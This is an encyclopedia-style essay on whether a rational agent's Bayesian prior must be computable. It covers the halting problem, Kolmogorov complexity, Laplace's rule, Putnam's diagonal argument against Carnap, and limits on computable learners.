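# Must a rational agent's prior be computable?

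## What a prior is, and what makes one computable

In Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree, a prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and a posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Bayesians broadly agree on how evidence should turn a prior into a posterior, but they disagree about which priors a rational reasoner may start from. One proposed restriction, drawn from the theory of computation, is that a rational prior must be computable, meaning that some algorithm can calculate every probability in it to any requested precision. This restriction limits what a reasoner can learn, but without it a reasoner may hold probabilities that no algorithm can calculate.

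Two norms make up the core of the Bayesian view. The first, probabilism, requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability: none can be negative, and degrees of belief in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must add up to 1. Philosophers call such beliefs coherent, and a common argument for coherence concerns betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation. If she is willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, the two bets together will lose her $5 whatever happens, because they cost $105 and return $100.

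The other norm, conditionalization, governs how probabilities change with evidence. When the reasoner learns some evidence E, they set the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero and rescale the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The new probability of a claim X is P(X and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

### Predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s

Much of the work on computable priors uses one simple task. A reasoner watches 0s and 1s appear one at a time and, before each symbol, states the probability that it will be a 1. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that this task is general because one can encode other learning problems in it.

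A prior for this task is a function μ that gives each finite binary sequence x the probability that the observations will begin with x. Coherence requires that the empty sequence have probability 1 and that, for every x, the probabilities of its two continuations add up to its own: μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). After observing x, a reasoner who conditionalizes must give probability μ(x1) / μ(x) to the next symbol being a 1. The prior therefore determines what the reasoner will expect after every possible history, so choosing a prior means choosing a method of learning.

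A reasoner can have a coherent prior and still learn nothing from experience. The uniform prior, for example, gives every sequence of length n the same probability, 2^-n. The probability that a 1 follows a sequence x, μ(x1) / μ(x), is therefore 1/2 for every x, even a million 1s in a row.

Suppose instead that the reasoner gives nearly all its probability to a fair coin, and 2^-100, less than one part in 10^30, to the hypothesis that every symbol will be a 1. Each 1 is twice as likely under the all-ones hypothesis as under the fair coin, so each 1 doubles the odds in favour of all ones. The online guide *Bayes' rule*, on Arbital, counts each doubling as one bit of evidence, which turns updating into addition. The all-ones hypothesis starts at about −100 bits and gains one bit with every 1. After 100 of them it is roughly as probable as the fair coin, and after 110 the odds are about 1,000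 to 1 in its favour. In a lottery example on Read the Sequences, a website of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, 28 bits are enough to raise the odds that a ticket is the winner from 1 in 131 million to about 2 to 1 in favour.

Conditionalization can't raise a prior probability of zero, however, because it only multiplies each hypothesis's probability by some factor. On the scale of bits, a probability of zero is minus infinity. If the reasoner had given the all-ones hypothesis a prior of zero, its probability would still be zero after a million 1s.

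Bits also measure how well a prior predicts. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability p to the symbol that then appeared loses −log₂ p bits: 1 bit if p was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, nothing if it was 1, and an infinite amount if it was 0. The successive forecasts multiply together to μ(x), so the losses add up to −log₂ μ(x). The uniform prior therefore loses exactly n bits on every sequence of length n. The prior that reserves 2^-100 for the all-ones hypothesis loses at most 100 bits on a run of 1s of any length, because its probability for the run never falls below 2^-100. Sterkenburg gives the general result that a prior that mixes hypotheses, and gives one of them weight w, loses at most −log₂ w bits more than that hypothesis on any sequence. This bound is finite for any positive weight, however small, but it doesn't exist for a weight of zero.

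### Turing machines and the halting problem

An algorithm is a procedure that one can carry out step by step without insight or luck. The standard formal version is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a finite table of instructions that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything an algorithm can. The model ignores limits of time and memory, so a computable prior may still take longer than the age of the universe to produce a single forecast. Computability is therefore a weak demand on a reasoner.

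One can write a finite table of instructions as a string of symbols, so one machine can read another's description, together with an input, and carry out the other's computation. A machine that can do this for every description is universal. An ordinary computer is universal apart from its finite memory.

The halting problem is to decide, for any given program, whether it will finish or run forever. No algorithm solves it. Suppose some program H did. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If it does, D loops forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if it halts and halts if it loops forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but there is no general way to confirm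 that a program will never stop.

An exact measure of simplicity faces the same obstacle. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal machine. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs to print more than a tiny fraction of the strings of that length. Switching universal machines changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines, since each can run a translator for the other. Sterkenburg cautions that this constant matters, because the complexity of a particular string can differ by any amount between two machines, depending on which two are chosen.

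No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity. We can lower an estimate of a string's complexity by finding shorter programs that print it, but an even shorter program that is still running may eventually print it too, so we can't tell when the estimate is correct.

### Grades of computability

Probabilities are real numbers, and most real numbers have endless digits with no pattern, so calculating one means approximating it. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual definition, which is that a real number r is computable if there is an algorithm that, given any n, returns a fraction within 2^-n of r. Every fraction is computable, and so is π, but most real numbers are not. This is because each computable number needs a program, and we can put all programs in a single numbered list, but there are too many real numbers for any such list.

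Two properties are weaker than computability, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) defines both under slightly different names. A number is semi-computable if an algorithm produces a sequence of fractions that never decreases and converges to it. For example, number all programs and let h be the sum of 2^-n over every n whose program halts. h is semi-computable because one can run all the programs side by side, a step at a time, and add 2^-n to a running total whenever program n halts. But h is not computable. If an algorithm could calculate h to any precision, one could run the programs until the total was less than 2^-n below h. Any of the first n programs still running then would never halt, because halting would add at least 2^-n to the total, taking it past h. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm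 can do.

A number is limit-computable if an algorithm produces guesses that converge to it, whether the guesses move up or down along the way. The ratio of two positive semi-computable numbers is an example, since its estimate can rise and fall as the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise. Each estimate of a semi-computable number is guaranteed to be a lower bound, but Hutter notes that limit-computability does not provide even that guarantee.

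The same grades apply to priors. A prior μ is computable if a single algorithm, given any finite sequence x and any n, returns μ(x) to within 2^-n. The same algorithm must work for every x, because each μ(x) could be a computable number with its own program even if no one program computed them all. If a computable prior gives x a positive probability, dividing μ(x1) by μ(x) shows that the forecast μ(x1) / μ(x) is also computable.

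A prior is semi-computable if one algorithm approximates every μ(x) from below. Hutter explains why a coherent semi-computable prior is also fully computable. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to 1, so lower bounds on all the others yield an upper bound on μ(x), and the two bounds converge to the true value. A prior that is semi-computable but not computable must therefore give the sequences of some length a total probability below 1, typically because it gives x0 and x1 together less than it gives x. The best-known example is the universal prior, a weighted mixture that covers every computable hypothesis.

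### Laplace's rule and a prior built on halting

Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession treats the symbols as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, where the bias is the chance of a 1. The prior spreads belief evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. Averaging over these biases gives a particular sequence of n tosses with s ones the probability s!(n−s)! / (n+1)!, and by division the probability that the next toss is a 1 is (s+1) / (n+2). After 8 ones in 10 tosses, the forecast is 9/12, or 75%. After 100 ones in a row, it is 101/102, and the log loss over that run is about 6.7 bits, compared with 100 bits for the uniform prior over sequences.

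Every number in these formulas is a fraction, so the prior can be computed, and with little computation. Nearly all the biases it ranges over are uncomputable numbers, which no algorithm can approximate to whatever precision is requested. The prior is still computable because the calculation uses only the average over all the biases, never an individual one.

Laplace's prior also shows that a reasoner can forecast well despite the rule about zero. The prior is spread evenly over a continuum, so each exact bias has probability zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of the claim that a coin is perfectly fair, but the claim that the bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51 has probability 0.02. No run of tosses can raise the probability of an exact bias above zero. Belief can still concentrate on narrower and narrower intervals around the true bias, which is all that good forecasting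 requires. A reasoner with this prior who sees only 1s becomes nearly certain that the next toss will give a 1, yet still gives probability zero to the claim that no 0 will ever appear.

A prior can be uncomputable because of its weights, even when every hypothesis is very simple. With the same numbering of programs, suppose there are two hypotheses for each n, both infinite sequences. Both begin with n−1 zeros followed by a 1, after which one continues with 1s forever and the other with 0s forever. The prior gives each pair a total weight of 2^-n. Two thirds of that weight goes to the sequence that continues with 1s if program n halts, and to the one that continues with 0s if it never halts.

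The weights sum to 1, the prior is coherent, and each sequence is easy to continue. But after n−1 zeros and a 1, the probability of another 1 is 2/3 if program n halts and 1/3 if it does not, so an algorithm that computed these forecasts even to the nearest tenth would solve the halting problem. Each forecast is a simple fraction, but no algorithm can compute all of them. They are limit-computable, though, because an algorithm can guess 1/3, run program n, and switch to 2/3 if the program halts. The guess changes at most once, and in general nobody can tell whether it will still change.

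### Three senses of "comes from a computable procedure"

The claim that rational beliefs must come from a computable procedure may be about how the beliefs are calculated, how they originate or how they are selected. A "computable prior" is computable in the first sense, meaning that an algorithm can calculate its probabilities. The theorems on what computable priors can learn depend on this sense.

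The claim about origin is that a computable physical process, such as the development of a brain or the training of a machine-learning system, produced the probabilities. Whether every physical process is computable is a further question, and Sterkenburg considers the thesis that nature is computable hard to evaluate. Even if the thesis is true, it does not obviously make every prior computable. A person with an ordinary brain can write down the definition of the halting prior and resolve to reason by it. Whether she then holds that prior depends on what having a probability requires. If it requires being disposed to act on the probability, there is a good case that she does not, because for most n she could not say which bets follow from the prior, and a computable brain can have only the dispositions that its own workings produce. That case is much weaker if a definition and a sincere commitment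 are enough. Conversely, a computable prior may have an origin that is not computable. Someone could choose between two computable priors by watching for the decay of an atom, which may not be a computable process.

The claim about selection is that an algorithm took the reasoner's information as input and returned this prior and no other. Objective Bayesians come close to this claim. Under their Principle of Indifference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a reasoner should spread belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. An even spread over the biases of a coin yields Laplace's rule. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, so two of them with the same information may start from different priors, both computable but neither selected by a rule. A rule can also select a prior that isn't computable. An algorithm could give every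 reasoner the definite instruction "Mix all semi-computable priors, with more weight on those that have shorter programs", but this leads to the universal prior, which no algorithm can compute. An argument that information should fix the prior therefore does not by itself show that the prior must be computable.

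## Arguments for and against requiring a computable prior

The main argument for the requirement starts from what reasoners are able to do. It has three premises:

1. No human, animal or machine can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.
2. A norm of rationality binds only those reasoners who can meet it. Philosophers put this as "ought" implies "can".
3. A reasoner has a prior only if it can calculate the prior's probabilities.

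It follows that no norm can require such a reasoner to hold an uncomputable prior.

This conclusion is only that an uncomputable prior is never obligatory. Lopez-Wild, who defends a version of the argument, distinguishes this from the claim that such a prior is forbidden. The stronger claim that a rational prior must be computable requires a further premise, that a rational reasoner has some coherent prior. Premises 1 and 3 then imply that whatever prior it has is computable. On this reading, computability is less a duty than a fact about which priors real reasoners can have. Premise 3 fails, however, if defining a prior and sincerely committing to it are enough to hold it.

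Belot's *That Does Not Compute* uses the case for computable priors against the philosopher David Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that the chances in a world are those given by the best scientific summary of its history, and that a rational reasoner's beliefs should follow the chances. Belot represents a history as an infinite binary sequence. If the sequence is computable, a good summary can state the pattern, which gives that exact history a positive chance. A reasoner who defers to chance must therefore give every computable sequence a positive prior probability. Some coherent priors do this, but a variant of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that none of them is computable. *Unprincipled* (Belot 2024) compares the requirement to a norm that requires people to square the circle or solve the halting problem. Belot concludes that Lewis's followers must change his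 account of chance, weaken the link between chance and belief, or explain how rationality can demand the impossible.

### Countable additivity and the infinite lottery

Lopez-Wild's version treats a reasoner as able to do whatever a Turing machine could do with as much time and memory as it needs, so the same limits apply to a person, a laptop and a dog. He uses this framework to address an old dispute about how probabilities add up.

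Everyone in the dispute accepts finite additivity, the rule that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite list of mutually exclusive events. As Easwaran notes in *Why Countable Additivity?*, its supporters often defend it on the grounds that much of standard probability theory depends on it. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If every ticket had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. If every ticket had probability zero, countable additivity would make the total zero, when it should be 1. Finite additivity alone allows every ticket to have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win.

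In *Beyond finite additivity*, Howson (2024) discusses a betting argument on the other side. Someone who gives each ticket probability zero should be willing to give away a bet that pays $1 if that ticket wins. If she gives away one such bet on every ticket, she loses $1 whichever ticket wins.

Lopez-Wild's theorem is that a computable probability measure on a countably generated space must be countably additive. A space is countably generated if one can build all its events from a single numbered list of basic ones. The proof uses the fact that an algorithm must produce its first estimate after reading only a finite part of its input. Suppose a machine receives a set of whole numbers as an endless list of answers (is 1 in the set, is 2 in the set, and so on) and must calculate the probability that the fair lottery's winning ticket is in the set. If every answer is yes, the set contains every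 number and the correct probability is 1, so after some finite number of answers, m, the machine must output an estimate above 1/2. It would have given the same estimate if every later answer had been no, but the set would then have been {1, ..., m}, whose probability in the fair lottery is zero. No machine can therefore calculate the fair lottery's probabilities for every set.

The theorem as stated in the 2024 preprint is too broad, and the way the machine receives the set matters. A counterexample uses only the sets of whole numbers that repeat with a fixed period from some point on, such as the even numbers or all the numbers above 100. This collection is countably generated, and each set in it has a finite description from which an algorithm can compute the fraction of all whole numbers the set contains in the long run: 1/2 for the even numbers, 1/3 for the multiples of 3, and 0 for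 any single number. Used as probabilities, these fractions are computable and finitely additive, but they are not countably additive, because each ticket has probability 0 and the set of all tickets has probability 1. The theorem does hold for a reasoner who gives a probability to every set of whole numbers and receives each set as a list of yes-or-no answers.

Lopez-Wild concludes that reasoners like us cannot have merely finitely additive beliefs if they are coherent, and that no norm can therefore require such beliefs. But de Finetti claimed that a fair lottery is permissible, and a computable reasoner can still believe in one as long as it considers only sets with a repeating pattern, though it cannot extend those beliefs to all sets. The dispute also does not affect the probabilities of finite observation sequences. Belot points out that any coherent prior over binary sequences, computable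 or not, is already countably additive over events of the form "the observations begin with x".

### Ideal and bounded norms

One can also reject premise 2. Lopez-Wild places his view between those of the philosophers Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. By his account, Carr's 2022 defence of "ideal epistemology" concerns what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe, and Carr accepts that humans can't meet its norms. Carr objects that norms fitted to human limits depend on convention and context. We call people irrational for delusional reasoning or for misreading statistics, but not for failing to memorise a million data points, although all of these reflect limits of human minds. Carr argues that only convention determines which limits count as excuses.

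Thorstad replied in 2024 that the line need not be conventional. Only an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the facts about its abilities that do not change over time, can excuse it. This includes the fixed capacity of working memory but not the beliefs that happen to occupy it. Thorstad accepts that what is rational will then vary with a person's abilities and the time and effort it takes to use them. The proposal may also excuse too much, since it would seem to excuse any bias that turned out to be as permanent as the size of working memory.

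Lopez-Wild thinks computability avoids both problems, because the Turing machine is the same for every reasoner and is not a convention. He also objects that everyone is irrational under ideal norms, so these norms don't distinguish a careful planner from someone who lives by horoscopes. But we can still rank people by how far they fall short of an ideal norm. If two people make bets of the same size, and one is guaranteed to lose $5 and the other $50, the first is closer to coherence.

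Whether "ought" implies "can" for belief depends on the purpose of the "ought". We call delusions irrational even though people can't drop them at will, so the principle can't require voluntary control. Lopez-Wild needs only a weaker version, on which a norm doesn't apply if no reasoner could meet it even in principle. This is plausible for norms meant to guide reasoners, since there is no point in telling someone to do what nobody can do. It is less plausible for norms for evaluating beliefs. A chess position can have a best move that no human player could find, and a player who misses it has played a worse move but isn't to blame. If norms of belief are evaluative in this way, the best prior might be uncomputable, and some defenders of the universal prior treat it as an ideal to approximate.

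### Why stop at computability?

A norm that requires a particular computable prior can also require the impossible, since computability puts no limit on time or memory. Lopez-Wild answers that every real reasoner is weaker than a universal Turing machine, so no reasoner can do what the machine can't. This is right, but a proof that a Turing machine can do something doesn't show that any person can. "Ought implies can" therefore makes computability a minimum requirement and supports stricter limits too. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies belief under several kinds of practical restriction, on the view that reasonably accurate beliefs still matter when perfect accuracy is impossible.

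The principle that no norm can demand an uncomputable calculation also limits conditionalization, one of the two core Bayesian norms. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) shows that some computable joint distributions have uncomputable conditional distributions. If the principle holds, reasoners with such priors have no duty to conditionalize in every case. Lopez-Wild accepts that this leaves open which rule they should use instead.

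A defender of ideal norms can ask why we should keep the limit of computability after setting aside limits of time and memory. A real reasoner will only ever face finitely many histories, and the halting prior is computable over any finite set of histories. For example, an algorithm could look up the prior's forecasts for the first million programs in a table with a million entries. The prior is uncomputable only because it covers infinitely many programs. The best reply is that a reasoner needs a method for whatever history comes up, and although the table exists, nobody knows how to fill it in.

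In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) make the more modest claim that computable probability theory is a fitting way to model the beliefs of more realistic reasoners. One can accept this as a reason to study computable priors without accepting that rationality requires them.

### Does a computable reasoner have a computable prior?

If an algorithm produces a reasoner's forecasts and returns one definite fraction for every history, then multiplying the forecasts gives a probability for every finite sequence, so they determine a computable prior. This is true even if the reasoner is trying to follow an uncomputable prior. For example, a reasoner who endorses the halting prior might run program n for a million steps, then forecast 2/3 if it halts in that time and 1/3 otherwise. These forecasts come from a computable prior that differs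 from the halting prior wherever a program halts after more than a million steps.

The result is different if the reasoner keeps revising its forecast for the same history, say after a minute, then after an hour, and so on without end. Its forecasts at any fixed deadline still define a computable prior, but over time they can converge to those of the halting prior, which is only limit-computable. Whether this reasoner's prior is computable depends on whether "its prior" means the probabilities it acts on at the deadline or those it would reach with unlimited thought. Premise 3 is plausible only under the first meaning.

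People rarely have numerical forecasts. They more often judge that one event is more probable than another, and Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* shows how to derive a prior from such comparisons. The method divides all the possibilities into equally likely parts and compares events with them. If there are eight parts, and a reasoner thinks rain is more likely than five of them together but less likely than six, its probability for rain is between 5/8 and 6/8. Smaller parts give a narrower range. If an algorithm can list all the reasoner's strict comparisons between basic events, and the comparisons satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one prior fits them and it is computable.

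The axioms are demanding because they require a reasoner to have coherent views about every pair of events. The theorem also assumes that one can split any event of positive probability into smaller events of positive probability. Laplace's prior meets this condition, but the earlier prior that reserved 2^-100 for the all-ones hypothesis does not, because that hypothesis is a single sequence, which can't be split.

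### Selecting a prior from judgements of surprise

Even a reasoner who wants a computable prior has to choose one. Lopez-Wild's *Testing for Priors*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a method for people who don't know which prior represents their beliefs. In his example, a student must predict tosses of irregular coins made of an unfamiliar material. The student cannot state a probability for every sequence of tosses, but can say which ones would be surprising.

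The student first writes an algorithm that lists surprising finite sequences at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with each level contained in the one before. The student then finds the compatible priors, those that give the sequences flagged at level n a total probability of at most 2^-n. Finally, the student picks one of these priors or mixes several.

Suppose that level n flags every sequence that begins with n ones. The uniform prior gives this a probability of 2^-n, so it is compatible. Laplace's prior gives it 1/(n+1), which is already too high at level 2, where 1/3 exceeds 1/4. If level n flagged runs of 2^n ones instead, Laplace's prior would pass. In the limit, both tests flag only the infinite sequence of all ones, so whether Laplace's prior passes depends on how quickly the runs lengthen from level to level. It is hard to see how a feeling of surprise could settle that. Lopez-Wild describes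 the flagged sequences as odd rather than impossible, but every prior compatible with either test gives the all-ones hypothesis probability zero, which no evidence can then raise.

His first theorem, that every test has at least one compatible prior that is computable, is false for some tests. It holds if some computable sequence escapes level 1, since a prior that gives that sequence probability 1 is compatible. But some algorithms list finite sequences that catch every computable infinite sequence and miss some uncomputable ones, and a test could use one such list at every level. A compatible prior would then have to give all its probability to the sequences that escape. If that prior were computable, an algorithm could build one of those sequences by repeatedly choosing a next symbol that kept the probability positive. That sequence would then be computable, which is impossible because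 the list catches every computable sequence.

The second theorem shows in what sense the method is "algorithmically implementable". An algorithm can eventually reject any incompatible prior, but no general procedure can confirm that a prior is compatible. The algorithm therefore rules out priors but does not select a single one.

For the last step, Lopez-Wild suggests mixing compatible priors. If an algorithm can list some of them and calculate a positive weight for each, their mixture is computable and also compatible. By a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, each prior in the mixture assigns probability 1 to the mixture's probabilities converging to its own as evidence accumulates. The choice among them therefore matters less in the long run, although it can matter a great deal before then. Compatibility also excludes fewer priors than one might want. For example, a prior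 that assigns probability 1 to an endless sequence of 0s passes both tests for runs of 1s. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that someone still has to choose the weights, and that subjective and objective Bayesians will disagree about how.

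## Why no computable prior can learn every computable pattern

For every computable prior, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict, however long the sequence runs. Putnam's 1963 argument for this was an objection to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was developing an inductive logic, a set of formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam held that an adequate inductive method must meet two conditions. For binary sequences, they amount to the following:

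1. If the symbols follow a computable sequence, then from some point on the method always gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2.
2. An algorithm can calculate the method's forecasts.

We can say that a prior learns a sequence if its forecasts behave as the first condition requires.

A prior can meet either condition alone. Laplace's rule meets the second. To meet the first, a prior can divide its probability among all the computable sequences, giving each a positive weight. This is possible because we can number the programs that generate them. As the observations rule out other sequences, the true sequence's share of the remaining weight approaches 1.

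Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no prior meets both conditions. Suppose that one does. It must give every finite sequence a positive probability, because every finite sequence is the beginning of some computable sequence, and a prior's forecasts are undefined after observations to which it gave probability zero. We can then build an infinite sequence one symbol at a time. If the prior's forecast for a 1 is at most 1/2, the next symbol is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. Every symbol in this sequence therefore had a forecast of at most 1/2. The sequence is also computable, because an algorithm can build it by running the prior's algorithm at each step, so the prior fails the first condition. Arguments that use a predictor's forecasts to construct a sequence it fails to predict are called diagonal arguments.

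The proof works if the algorithm returns exact fractions. If it returns only approximations and a forecast is exactly 1/2, we may never be able to rule out that it is slightly higher or lower. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2016) avoids this problem with a sequence that continues with 0s until the forecast for another 0 is clearly above 1/2, then has a 1, and repeats this process forever. Each run of 0s ends, because any beginning followed by endless 0s is a computable sequence, which the prior is supposed to learn. The whole sequence is therefore computable and contains infinitely many 1s, each of which had a forecast below 1/2.

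### The construction applied to Laplace's rule

After s ones in n symbols, Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (s+1) / (n+2). The first construction, with ties going to 1, begins like this:

| Symbols so far | Forecast for a 1 | Next symbol | Probability that symbol had |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
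| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The alternation never ends. Whenever the numbers of 1s and 0s are equal, the forecast is 1/2 and the next symbol is a 1. That puts the 1s one ahead, so the forecast rises above 1/2 and the next symbol is a 0. Laplace's rule never learns this sequence because it counts the 1s and ignores their order. It loses at least one bit at every step and about 103 bits over the first 100 symbols, slightly more than the uniform prior's 100. A predictor that follows the rule "alternate, starting with a 1" loses nothing.

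We could repair the prior by giving half its weight to the alternating sequence and half to Laplace's rule. The first forecast for a 1 is then 3/4, so the construction starts with a 0. This refutes the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The repaired prior learns the old sequence but not this new one. We can add the new sequence too, and keep making such repairs, but each repaired prior is still computable, so the construction still produces a sequence it doesn't learn.

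The prior gives the first n symbols of the constructed sequence a probability of at most 2^-n, so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero. Therefore, no computable prior can give every computable sequence a positive probability, a fact Belot used against Lewis's account of chance.

### The dispute with Carnap

Putnam rejected the idea that one could define, once and for all, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. If one could, he argued, a computer that followed the definition would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. Given all the observations, it would predict as well as the best possible scientist with the best possible theories, without coming up with any theories itself. Putnam found this incredible and took the diagonal argument to show that no such machine could exist.

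One of Carnap's two replies was that his published systems dealt with objects in no particular order, so the difficulty did not arise for them. But he also planned to extend his work to ordered objects. Sterkenburg argues that Carnap should have accepted that a method for ordered objects is too weak if it cannot learn that position matters.

The other reply was that an inductive logic need only consider "laws of finite span", under which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. The rule "alternate" has a span of one. Putnam's example, that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, has no finite span, because a long run of non-red objects is sometimes followed by a red one and sometimes not. Carnap said no physicist would take such a law seriously.

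This restriction avoids the contradiction. An algorithm can list every sequence that follows a deterministic law of finite span, so a computable prior can give each of them a positive weight and learn them all. The sequence that this prior fails to learn is computable but follows no law of finite span, so Carnap could say that the failure doesn't matter.

Putnam answered that existing inductive methods could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate reconstruction of them must be able to do so too. He is probably right about that law, since someone who saw red at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 might well guess it. But his first condition covers every computable pattern, because he holds that our actual methods would eventually detect any of them. If human reasoners are computable, that claim is false, because the diagonal argument applies to them too.

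### Adding hypotheses as they are proposed

Putnam thought a different method could succeed where Carnap's failed. In this method, scientists list hypotheses in the order they are proposed and predict with the earliest one that fits all the observations so far. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, only finitely many others come before it on the list, and the observations eventually refute every false one among them. From then on, the method always predicts correctly. A Bayesian who only conditionalizes can't add a new hypothesis this way, because conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero.

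The diagonal argument still applies to the method, however, if an algorithm makes the proposals. Suppose the algorithm proposes every endlessly repeating pattern, shortest first: all 0s, all 1s, then the patterns that repeat 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so on. We can make every prediction wrong by always writing the opposite symbol. The method first predicts a 0, so we write a 1. "All 1s" is now the earliest pattern that fits, so we write a 0. The earliest that fits 10 is "repeat 10", which predicts a 1, so we write another 0. The earliest that fits 100 is "repeat 100", which also predicts a 1. Continuing this way produces a 1 followed by endless 0s. The method gets every symbol of this very simple sequence wrong because the sequence does not repeat from the start, so the algorithm never proposes it.

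Adding more proposals to the list does not solve the problem. The list and the rule for using it still form a single algorithm that turns observations into predictions, even if the proposals depend on the observations, so some computable sequence makes every prediction wrong. An algorithm can list all programs, but some programs eventually stop producing symbols, and no algorithm can remove exactly those. A method that waits for such a program's next symbol might wait forever.

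Putnam knew this and treated the source of the proposals as external to the method. His reply therefore works only if that source does something no algorithm can do. Scientific invention might do this, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out, since for any finite record of past proposals, some algorithm could have produced it. Sterkenburg also reports an objection by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, who asked in 1994 why Putnam's method should have access to such a source if Carnap's methods do not.

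Kelly and colleagues considered a more modest defence of Putnam, which treats his method as a general recipe. For every computable sequence, some computable version of the recipe learns it, although no single version learns them all. But Sterkenburg points out that the same is true of Bayesian mixtures. For every computable sequence, some computable prior gives it positive weight and so learns it. The diagonal argument therefore shows a limit on computable predictors in general and gives no reason to prefer Putnam's method to a Bayesian one.

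### Calibration

A similar construction defeats forecasters who aim only to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes.

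Suppose it rains on exactly those days when the forecast chance of rain is at most 1/2. The forecasts are then badly wrong both on the days when it rains and on the days when it doesn't. This happens to Laplace's rule on the alternating sequence, where a 1 follows every forecast of exactly 1/2 and a 0 follows every higher forecast.

This failure affects any rule that turns past outcomes into a single definite forecast, whether or not the rule is computable or Bayesian. Computability affects only which sequences cause the failure. If an algorithm calculates the forecasts, at least one of those sequences is computable. The uncomputable prior that gives weight to every computable sequence fails only on uncomputable ones. In a 1985 comment on Oakes's paper, Dawid concluded that there can be no universal learning machine, which is the lesson people usually draw from Putnam's argument.

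### A cost of combining computability with Bayesian updating

Putnam's argument applies to every computable forecaster, Bayesian or not, so it cannot show that Bayesian updating itself limits a learner. *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism* (Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, 1988) describes a learning problem that an uncomputable Bayesian can solve and a computable non-Bayesian can solve, but no computable Bayesian can. It also shows that a machine can behave in a Bayesian way on this problem, so computable Bayesians don't fail because the updating is uncomputable.

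*Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry* (Juhl, 1993) reaches a similar result for a general type of learning problem. If such a problem is solvable at all, some prior allows a Bayesian to solve it, but this is no longer true if the learner's computing ability is limited. *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners* (Martin and Osherson, 1995) considers a learner who must find out whether an endless series of heads and tails belongs to a given set. A learner without computational limits can succeed by calculating, after each toss, the probability that the series belongs to the set, but the paper shows that a computable learner should not proceed in this way.

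In *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025), Belot describes earlier work that suggests one reason for this limitation. When the task is to find a program that generates the observations, computable learners can succeed at some versions only if they sometimes guess programs that don't fit the observations so far. Checking whether a program fits can take forever, because the program may never produce the symbol being checked, so it can help to guess without checking. Conditionalization does not allow this, since it immediately gives a refuted hypothesis probability zero.

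### Predicting correctly without becoming confident

Bayesian updating has a different drawback when the task is only to predict the next symbol. Belot illustrates this with self-describing sequences. If all programs are numbered, a sequence is self-describing when the number of zeros before its first 1 is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. For example, a sequence that begins with 5,000 zeros and then a 1 is self-describing if program 5,000 generates it.

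A simple algorithm makes only one mistake on each self-describing sequence. It predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, which it gets wrong, then counts the 0s and runs the program with that number. But on a sequence that isn't self-describing, that program may never produce a symbol, and then the algorithm makes no prediction.

A computable prior must always give a forecast, so its probability for the correct next symbol cannot approach 1 on every self-describing sequence. If it did, we could calculate each forecast to within 0.1 and round it to 0 or 1. This algorithm would always make a prediction and, on any self-describing sequence, would always be right from some point on. But a program can write as many 0s as its own number, then a 1, and then at each step the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can use its own number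 in this way. The sequence it writes is self-describing, and the algorithm is wrong about every symbol after the first 1.

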